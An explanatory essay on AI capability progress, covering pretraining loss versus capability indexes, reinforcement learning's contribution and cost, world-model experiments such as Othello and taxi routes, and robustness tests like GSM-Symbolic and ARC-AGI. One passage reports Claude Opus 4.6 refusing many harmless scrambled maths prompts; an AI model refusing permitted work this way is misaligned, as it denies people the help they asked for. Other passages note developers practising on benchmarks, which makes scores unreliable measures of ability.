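Loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points on one index and 18 on the other. At five points per doubling of task length, an 18-point gain corresponds to tasks about 12 times as long. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 9 to 12 points lower. GPT-5.5, released 14 months after GPT-4.5, has a similar loss but scores 158.7 on the public index, 21 points higher.

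Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. The comparison measures everything that changed after pretraining, including the far greater computing power o3 uses per question because it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same problem across the whole industry, because heavier RL, longer answers and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another.

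DeepSeek provides a cleaner case because it disclosed that it built its reasoning model R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, has 139.7. The 6.6-point gain came from post-training and longer answers, with no new pretraining.

The gain at equal loss depends on the base model as well as on RL, because RL can only reinforce good answers that a model already sometimes gives. If o3's RL training had started from a network with random parameters, there would have been almost nothing to reward. The comparison shows how much a company could improve a base model of a certain quality with RL, and the gain might be quite different for a better or worse base model.

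### Anthropic's models in 2026

Anthropic's figures suggest that both pretraining and reinforcement learning have contributed to progress this year. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the score on Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points. But Anthropic's internal models had lower losses and higher scores than the models it had released by the same month.

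| Month in 2026 | Model released by then | Loss and score | Internal model's loss and score | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248, 174.6 | 0.238, 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243, 177.4 | 0.231, 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237, 179.4 | 0.225, 186.3 | 6.9 |

These losses are in different units from OpenAI's. On average, a loss about 0.011 lower went with a score about four points higher. This probably overstates the effect of better prediction, because companies finish training a model some time before releasing it, so the internal models may also have had newer post-training. There are also only three pairs. Still, this pattern would be odd if pretraining had stopped mattering.

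### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Ivanov also used his 19 open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their parameters) to estimate the contribution of everything except pretraining loss. He fitted the formula

ECI = β₀ + β₁ × loss + β₂ × release date

so that β₂ is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula fits well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores, and it made no real difference whether Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or other material.

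The effects of loss and release date can be separated here because the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A small recent model may predict text no better than a much larger one from early 2025. If it still scores higher, something other than loss must explain the difference.

The 52% need not come from RL. It also includes gains from longer answers, from training on text written by a stronger company's model, which is still next-token prediction, and from practice on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers practise on benchmarks more than others do. The estimate leaves out the jump that came when companies first turned chatbots into reasoning models, because all 19 had already made it. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed frontier models. When he restricted the data to one developer, the result sometimes changed considerably,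 though 52% stayed within the error range.

The remaining 48% isn't a clean measure of pretraining's contribution either, because the 13.3 points come from a line through record-setting models, while the 6.9 points come from all 19 models.

The share was much higher at OpenAI for a while. Mowshowitz argues that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the public index, with little difference in loss, which supports his argument. But OpenAI hardly improved its base models in that time, so the high share reflects its choices as much as the merits of the two methods.

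### Why the indexes show no break in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the top ECI score did not accelerate to match. It has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's own index let models write as much as is useful, so either kind of improvement raises the score. To use invented figures, a company might gain 14 points in 2025, 2 from better prediction and 12 from better use of additional tokens, then another 14 in 2026, 9 from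 prediction and 5 from tokens. Its score would rise in a straight line even though the contribution from each cause had changed abruptly.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. One could test it by making OpenAI's successive models answer without any written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should stay fairly flat until the end of 2025 and then rise sharply. The part about prediction already has some support. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found that the ability to reason without written steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

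The smooth line may also obscure differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both speed-ups, and that Anthropic adopted it later. The data are sparse, but if this is right, RL explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than help from AI coding agents, which is the popular explanation.

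### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

If RL merely makes a model use what it learned from text, next-token prediction deserves credit for much of the gain at equal loss. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RL could make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten test problems on any attempt, and after RL it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 63%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 99% of the problems and the trained model only about 70%.

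Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Given enough attempts, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

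Results at large values of k need careful interpretation, because a model can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and usually found at least one sound solution. Guessing also can't explain the results on code, since a random program almost never passes its tests.

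The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their RL runs were too short and too narrow. For *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks the trained model did better at every k they tried, including tasks on which the starting model failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already good, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue's team had found. The starting model had also learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, so it wasn't purely a product of next-token prediction on human text.

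Both results can be true if the outcome depends on how far a task lies from what the base model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so that they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. RL raised pass@128 only on problems a little harder than those the model had mastered, not on problems it already solved reliably or on those far beyond its ability. For problems set in an unfamiliar context, RL worked only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

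RL can therefore build new ability, at least in small models, but it builds from what the model learned in pretraining. The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one also loses its meaning at the extreme. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including the proof of a theorem nobody has proved. If the model would need 10³⁰ attempts to write that proof, it is not helpful to say it already knew the proof.

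### What more RL would cost

Whether RL can keep carrying progress depends on how its gains scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for an RL counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

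R₀ is the pass rate before RL, C is the compute spent on RL, A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose B is 1, and a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 40% after 10 units of compute. Tripling the compute brings it to 50%, and tripling it again brings it to 56%, after which more compute can add at most four points.

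Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and could then predict the second half closely. Many choices that researchers argue about changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling but not the ceiling itself. A larger base model had a higher ceiling, and it passed the final result of an 8-billion-parameter model with about a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. This is further evidence that better pretraining makes RL more productive. However, Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on held-out problems of the same kind as those in training, so the curves don't show how far the gains extend to other tasks.

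Toby Ord tried to estimate in October 2025 what RL costs compared with pretraining.

1. In OpenAI's charts for o1, letting the model think 100 times as long raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.
2. At that rate, RL needs 10,000 times the compute to achieve what thinking 100 times as long achieves.
3. Other researchers had estimated that thinking about 1,000 times as long is worth 100 times as much pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.
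4. RL would therefore need about a million times the compute to match one such step.

Scaling up RL at first added little to the total compute used for training because companies had used so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that xAI had roughly reached this point with Grok 4 and that the other companies were close, so the period when RL could bring gains for little extra compute was nearly over.

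The million is a very rough figure. It rests mainly on OpenAI's charts of one competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. It also assumes that RL methods stay as they are. OpenAI's models kept improving without much change in loss for at least a few more months. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has an ECI of 153.3, against 150 for GPT-5 in August. Since then the loss has fallen as well, so we can't use the index's continued rise to judge whether Ord was right about RL. But the companies have returned to improving pretraining, which is at least what we would expect if RL alone had become expensive.

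### Which version of the bet fits

This evidence fits the version of the bet that combines pretraining with RL. Pretraining alone could perhaps have reached o3's level, but it would have taken longer. GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, matching o3 would have required a loss of about 0.85, which OpenAI didn't reach until 2026. Two models are a weak basis for a trend. GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, so the required loss may have been even lower.

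Pretraining and RL are also becoming harder to separate. Companies train new base models partly on text written by earlier, RL-trained models, so next-token prediction can teach a new model skills that an earlier one learned through RL. Kaplan expects some next-token prediction to move into the RL stage if developers ever agree to limit pretraining loss.

Combining pretraining with RL works best in subjects where a program can check the answer, which is a weakness when it comes to understanding-like behaviour. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined in April 2026, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no other tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their RL at this kind of task,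 although it had only a year of earlier scores to compare with. If that is the reason, RL mainly improves the abilities developers target, and broader generalisation still has to come from pretraining.

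## Whether models trained on prediction build world models

If broad generalisation has to come from pretraining, much depends on whether next-token prediction builds world models inside a network. Nobody can write down all the states and rules behind ordinary text, so most researchers study small worlds. They generate sequences from a world whose rules they know, train a network from scratch to predict the next token, and compare what it learned with the world's actual states and rules. These experiments bear on the last part of the bet, that ability generalises. They can show whether prediction produced a world model in a particular case, but the networks are small and the worlds are far simpler than the one people write about.

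### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records only where each disc went, so finding the legal moves requires working out the current colours.

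Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists. It had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. It was given neither the board nor the rules, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4 from the games. After training, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network only on games that didn't begin with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

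They then looked for the board inside the transformer by training a probe, here a small two-layer network, to label each square as black, white or empty from the transformer's internal activity. At the best layer it got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained transformer got at least 25% wrong. A linear probe always got at least 20% wrong, which weakened the evidence, because only success with a simple probe is convincing.

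*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear probe works well on the same network if it labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. The network predicts moves for both sides, so this is the more useful way to store the board. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which no linear function can do.

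To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited its internal activity. To turn the disc on E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers draw on activity that still reflects the old board. If the network uses its board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

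When Li et al. (2023) edited the Othello network's internal board state, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. For a position with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors after the edit, against 2.68 for the network's original predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I give most weight to this second result, because those boards can't have appeared in the network's training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled boards.

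### A street map that could not exist

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set a harder test, using taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained transformers on routes written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of points were valid. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from the models' internal activity.

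Making legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

They therefore compared longer continuations. A model with a coherent map should treat two routes to the same intersection alike if they share a destination, because they allow exactly the same continuations. It should also distinguish between different positions, since these allow different continuations. They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones and letting it continue.

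| Routes used in training | Probe finds the intersection | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors by a model with the right map can't explain this, because when they added errors to true directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

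Vafa and colleagues then applied their tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on tournament games. The random-game network treated 98% of identical positions alike, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every detour rate tested. The tournament network treated none of the identical positions alike, and only 5% of its games stayed legal with 10% detours. Training on random games therefore produced a much more coherent world model than training on purposeful play, and the famous Othello success and the famous failure agree once the training data are similar.

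The Othello comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because there were about 180 times as many random games as tournament games to train on. The taxi models separate them better. The model trained with varying traffic had 17 times as many parameters and 14 times as much data as the one trained on plain shortest routes, but its map was no more coherent. The random-route model did far better, though it was the same size as the varying-traffic model and had only 2.8 times as much data. Training only on good routes gives a model no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

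Web text is probably more varied than a log of efficient taxi routes but less varied than a set of random ones. People write with a purpose, so many possible situations never appear. But they also describe mistakes, argue with one another and ask odd questions.

### Orbits without gravity

A network might track its world well enough for its training task without learning anything it can use on other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million solar systems (20 billion tokens), and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

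They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it some of the true values. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already tracked masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. Its predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had the true state of each system to work with.

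Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying they were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The test was small, the models are now well over a year old, and the task tested whether they recognised an unlabelled quantity as much as whether they could use Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the way the 2025 study turned coordinates into tokens. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe on the token embeddings recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, so the network's representation of position was too distorted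 for it to calculate distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers directly on coordinates and varied how many past positions each received as input. When a transformer received only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it received 100, a probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The transformer given 100 positions also had a world model, but one closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. It predicted better too, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

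This is a serious problem for the argument that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. Newton's law covers rockets and tides as well as orbits, but that breadth doesn't help a network that only has to predict orbits. It might help if the same network also had to predict rockets and tides, just as a model trained on varied text has to predict many different things. Nobody has tried training the planetary models this way.

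### How a network can pass one test and fail another

The tests measure different things. A probe shows that information about the state is present, and editing that information shows that the network uses it for its usual task. The continuation tests check whether the network's behaviour fits a single consistent world. Further training on a new task shows whether the network can apply what it has already learned.

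In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues found an intermediate case in Othello. They trained a network further to output the whole board. When its board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the correct one. The network had kept "enough of" the board to predict the next move and represented the rest imprecisely. As with the models that matched in loss but differed in behaviour, next-token training did little to reward a more accurate representation.

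Partial world models can still be useful. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict whether black or white had more discs on an Othello board. One first trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. Among the types of network they tried, those that did better on their test of world models also tended to do better on new tasks like this one.

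Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that separates legal from illegal next tokens after every possible legal sequence has recovered the world completely. But being nearly right on average isn't enough, because the remaining errors can all lie in situations that are rare in the data, such as when a taxi has just taken a wrong turn.

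### What researchers have traced in large models

Large language models are harder to study because nobody has the true state to compare them with. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need the true state, for single prompts. The researchers built a simplified copy of part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation, with units that were easier to interpret, and traced which units influenced which. They checked these findings by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

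When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first produced activity representing Texas, which led it to answer "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model combined two facts, since the replacement would not have affected a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

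The researchers also found planning in rhymed verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model showed activity representing "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the second line, then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit". Next-token training therefore produced a model that prepared for a word several tokens ahead, although a line of verse needs much less planning than a novel.

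The model's way of doing arithmetic looked less like a textbook method. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. In a 2024 paper, Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in open models. Individual units responded to simple patterns in the numbers, such as the answer falling in a certain range, and many of these partial rules together made the right answer the most probable. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and Vafa and colleagues cite the paper in support of their own results.

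A bag of rules is more general than a table of memorised sums, but less reliable than the method taught in schools. If each rule covers only some numbers, accuracy should drop where few rules apply, such as on very long sums. A chain of thought can avoid much of this problem. A larger model could also overcome it by having more rules or replacing them with something simpler, but these studies included too few model sizes to show which happens.

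A coherent world model would also treat equivalent descriptions alike. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. They described the same possible seatings in two ways and checked whether the model accepted the same further statements after each description. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed this test for only 21% of situations. The models are old, and the test is strict because one inconsistent answer out of five counts as a failure.

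Tracing won't soon settle whether frontier models build world models. Anthropic's researchers found their 2025 tracing method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When discussing modern language models on its research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team writes that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a similar change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

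The examples of recall and planning show that large models sometimes use structured internal states. But researchers chose the prompts, and success on a quarter of them doesn't show how often models use similarly structured states on the rest.

### Does scale make world models more coherent?

If the bet on scaling is right, world models should become more coherent as prediction loss falls. Few studies have tested this directly, and most used small networks.

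Detkov and Thomson (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* They built artificial worlds of places connected by actions. In one, the action "left" always undoes "right", so if the training data show that "left" leads from place 2 to place 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They left some such facts out of the training data and tested whether the network could infer them.

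Detkov and Thomson trained a network to predict each next place on two-step paths. It learned everything it saw but almost none of the facts that followed from it. Accuracy on those unseen facts stayed at chance, below 1%, even with a network 17 times as large, a world eight times as large or training 20 times as long. Detkov and Thomson then trained the largest network on the same paths but hid the middle place, and accuracy rose to 97%.

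Their explanation is that a network that is given the middle place can predict each step by looking up one fact. Nothing then requires it to represent a place the same way when it is the result of an action as when it is a starting point. If the middle place is hidden, the network has to produce an internal representation of it to which it can apply the next action, so the two representations become alike. A rule learned from one part of the world can then apply everywhere.

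The result carried over to language models. Detkov and Thomson took pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and trained them further on facts about renamed people. Some sentences named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") and others left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The models could supply about 1% of the missing grandparents and similar facts with the first wording, and 73% with the second. In a larger test, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of more natural articles, the figures were 0% and 81%.

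The language models used next-token prediction in both cases and only the sentences differed, so this is weaker evidence against next-token prediction than it may seem. Ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence, and it states many facts in both directions, so a model may not need to infer them. But neither wording taught the models to get from "parent" to "child", probably because a parent can have several children. The models were also weak at longer inferences. In one artificial world, accuracy was 95% on facts one inference away from the data, 49% at two and 15% at three. Training on longer paths helped.

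Other studies report more benefit from scale. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict what happens next in text-based environments kept a coherent state over long interactions, given enough scale and varied enough experience. Their robustness depended heavily on the range of behaviour in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes recovered places and dates more accurately from larger Llama 2 models, up to 70 billion parameters. If the bet is right, probes should recover places better as models grow, but the taxi models show that a probe can succeed even when a model's map is impossible.

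The gains from size don't always continue. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes for a pairing stated in the prompt did little better than chance on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. They did better on models with a billion or more, but about equally well on all of those. On Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters told different situations apart 57% of the time, against 23% for the 8-billion version, but was only slightly better at treating identical situations alike (25% against 18%).

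Another approach is to change what the network predicts. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to compress the past into one compact state. They trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, which made the internal states more compact and improved planning compared with next-token prediction alone.

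For the planetary tokens, Liu and colleagues found a scaling law in a simplified version of the task:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

The left side is the part of the true position that a linear probe can't recover, V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data cuts the unrecovered part by 55%, but doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. With 7,000 bins, as in the original experiment, the improvement slowed sharply as the data approached 100 million tokens, and making the network wider didn't help.

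Varied data helped more consistently. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained many chess models on random and high-quality games, then searched for legal games that would lead them to produce an illegal move. They found such games for every model, but some datasets and training methods made the models much more reliable. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues from behaviour alone that a lack of linguistic variety in the training data explains poor generalisation to new sentence structures better than a lack of scale does.

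On this evidence, adding more of the same data and enlarging the network are poor ways to repair an incoherent world model, while data that cover more situations often help a great deal. This supports the bet on scaling only if larger training sets are also more varied. They probably were while developers were adding new parts of the web, but repeating old text adds no variety.

No published study seems to have measured coherence across a family of general language models trained on the same text at several sizes, which would be the most useful experiment. Pythia and Delphi are open families of this kind, so a university group could apply the continuation tests to them now, using games or places that the training text only partly describes. Coherence that stayed flat as the loss fell would be strong evidence against the bet, especially if the models still failed the tests after training on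 more varied text.

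## Behavioural tests of understanding in frontier models

Few people outside the companies that make GPT-6 and Claude can examine the models' internals, but anyone can test their behaviour. Since 2019 researchers have designed several tests that a model should not be able to pass just by recalling its training text. These tests bear on whether ability generalises, which is the last step in the bet on scaling. They become less informative with age, because developers can train on similar problems once a test is well known. They also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL unless someone tests base models too.

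### Reworded and padded sums

The GSM8K school mathematics problems have been public since 2021, so models may have memorised some of the answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should score about the same on the new versions. The score of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed (95% to 94.9%).

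Even the drops in weaker models are partly in doubt. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers, which could explain half of those eight cases. But with only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

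Mirzadeh and colleagues' best-known result came from adding an irrelevant remark to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%.

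Their results for three sizes of Gemma 2 also allow a rough check on the effect of scale. When the problems had two extra relevant conditions, the models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters kept 11%, 53% and 72% of their scores on the reworded problems. With an irrelevant remark instead, they kept 39%, 28% and 34%. The larger models therefore lost a much smaller share of their scores to the extra conditions, but not to the irrelevant remark.

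One explanation is that many of the distractions were ambiguous, which would make them hard for any model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its padded problems, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude, which reproduced the large drop. Another model then removed every problem with an added remark that might reasonably affect the answer, such as a second price for the same item. On the 117 problems that remained, scores fell by at most two points, even for the version of GPT-4o from the original study.

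This shows that the original drop is poor evidence of a failure to reason. But the filtering used a model to identify ambiguous remarks, and it may have removed fair questions that models often get wrong. The kiwi problem seems fair to me, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

Other tests give newer models a clearer advantage. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that distractions badly hurt GPT-4o mini but not the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), rewording school problems lowered small models' scores by 9% to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed fairly stable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the layout of competition problems, for example by writing the text vertically. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro,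 and by about half for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts, so its result is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

### Puzzles that are new to everyone

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) in 2019 to test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill every area enclosed by a green outline with yellow. The three versions of ARC-AGI place different demands on the solver.

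| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few grids | 20% (2020 contest winner) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out a game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with its reasoning retained) |

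Making base models larger did little to solve the first version of ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that base models still did poorly on it in March 2026, and that the breakthrough came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The Foundation concludes that base models can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them. That goes further than the evidence, because a puzzle may need more steps of computation than a model can do without writing out its reasoning. But the result counts against the strongest claim for scaling, that pretraining alone is enough.

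The best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams passed 85% on hidden puzzles a year later.

High scores on the first two versions may partly reflect training on ARC or similar puzzles. The Foundation noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public leaderboard. Opus 4.5 had scored about the same the year before, on a different set of puzzles. A score that high therefore doesn't require broad understanding.

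ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The hidden games differ deliberately from the public ones. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a cap for models that beat the human figure. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, but a model that matched people on just the first of five levels in every game would still score 6.7%. When the test launched, no frontier model scored above 0.5%.

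In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which the models could identify what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about the game as a whole.

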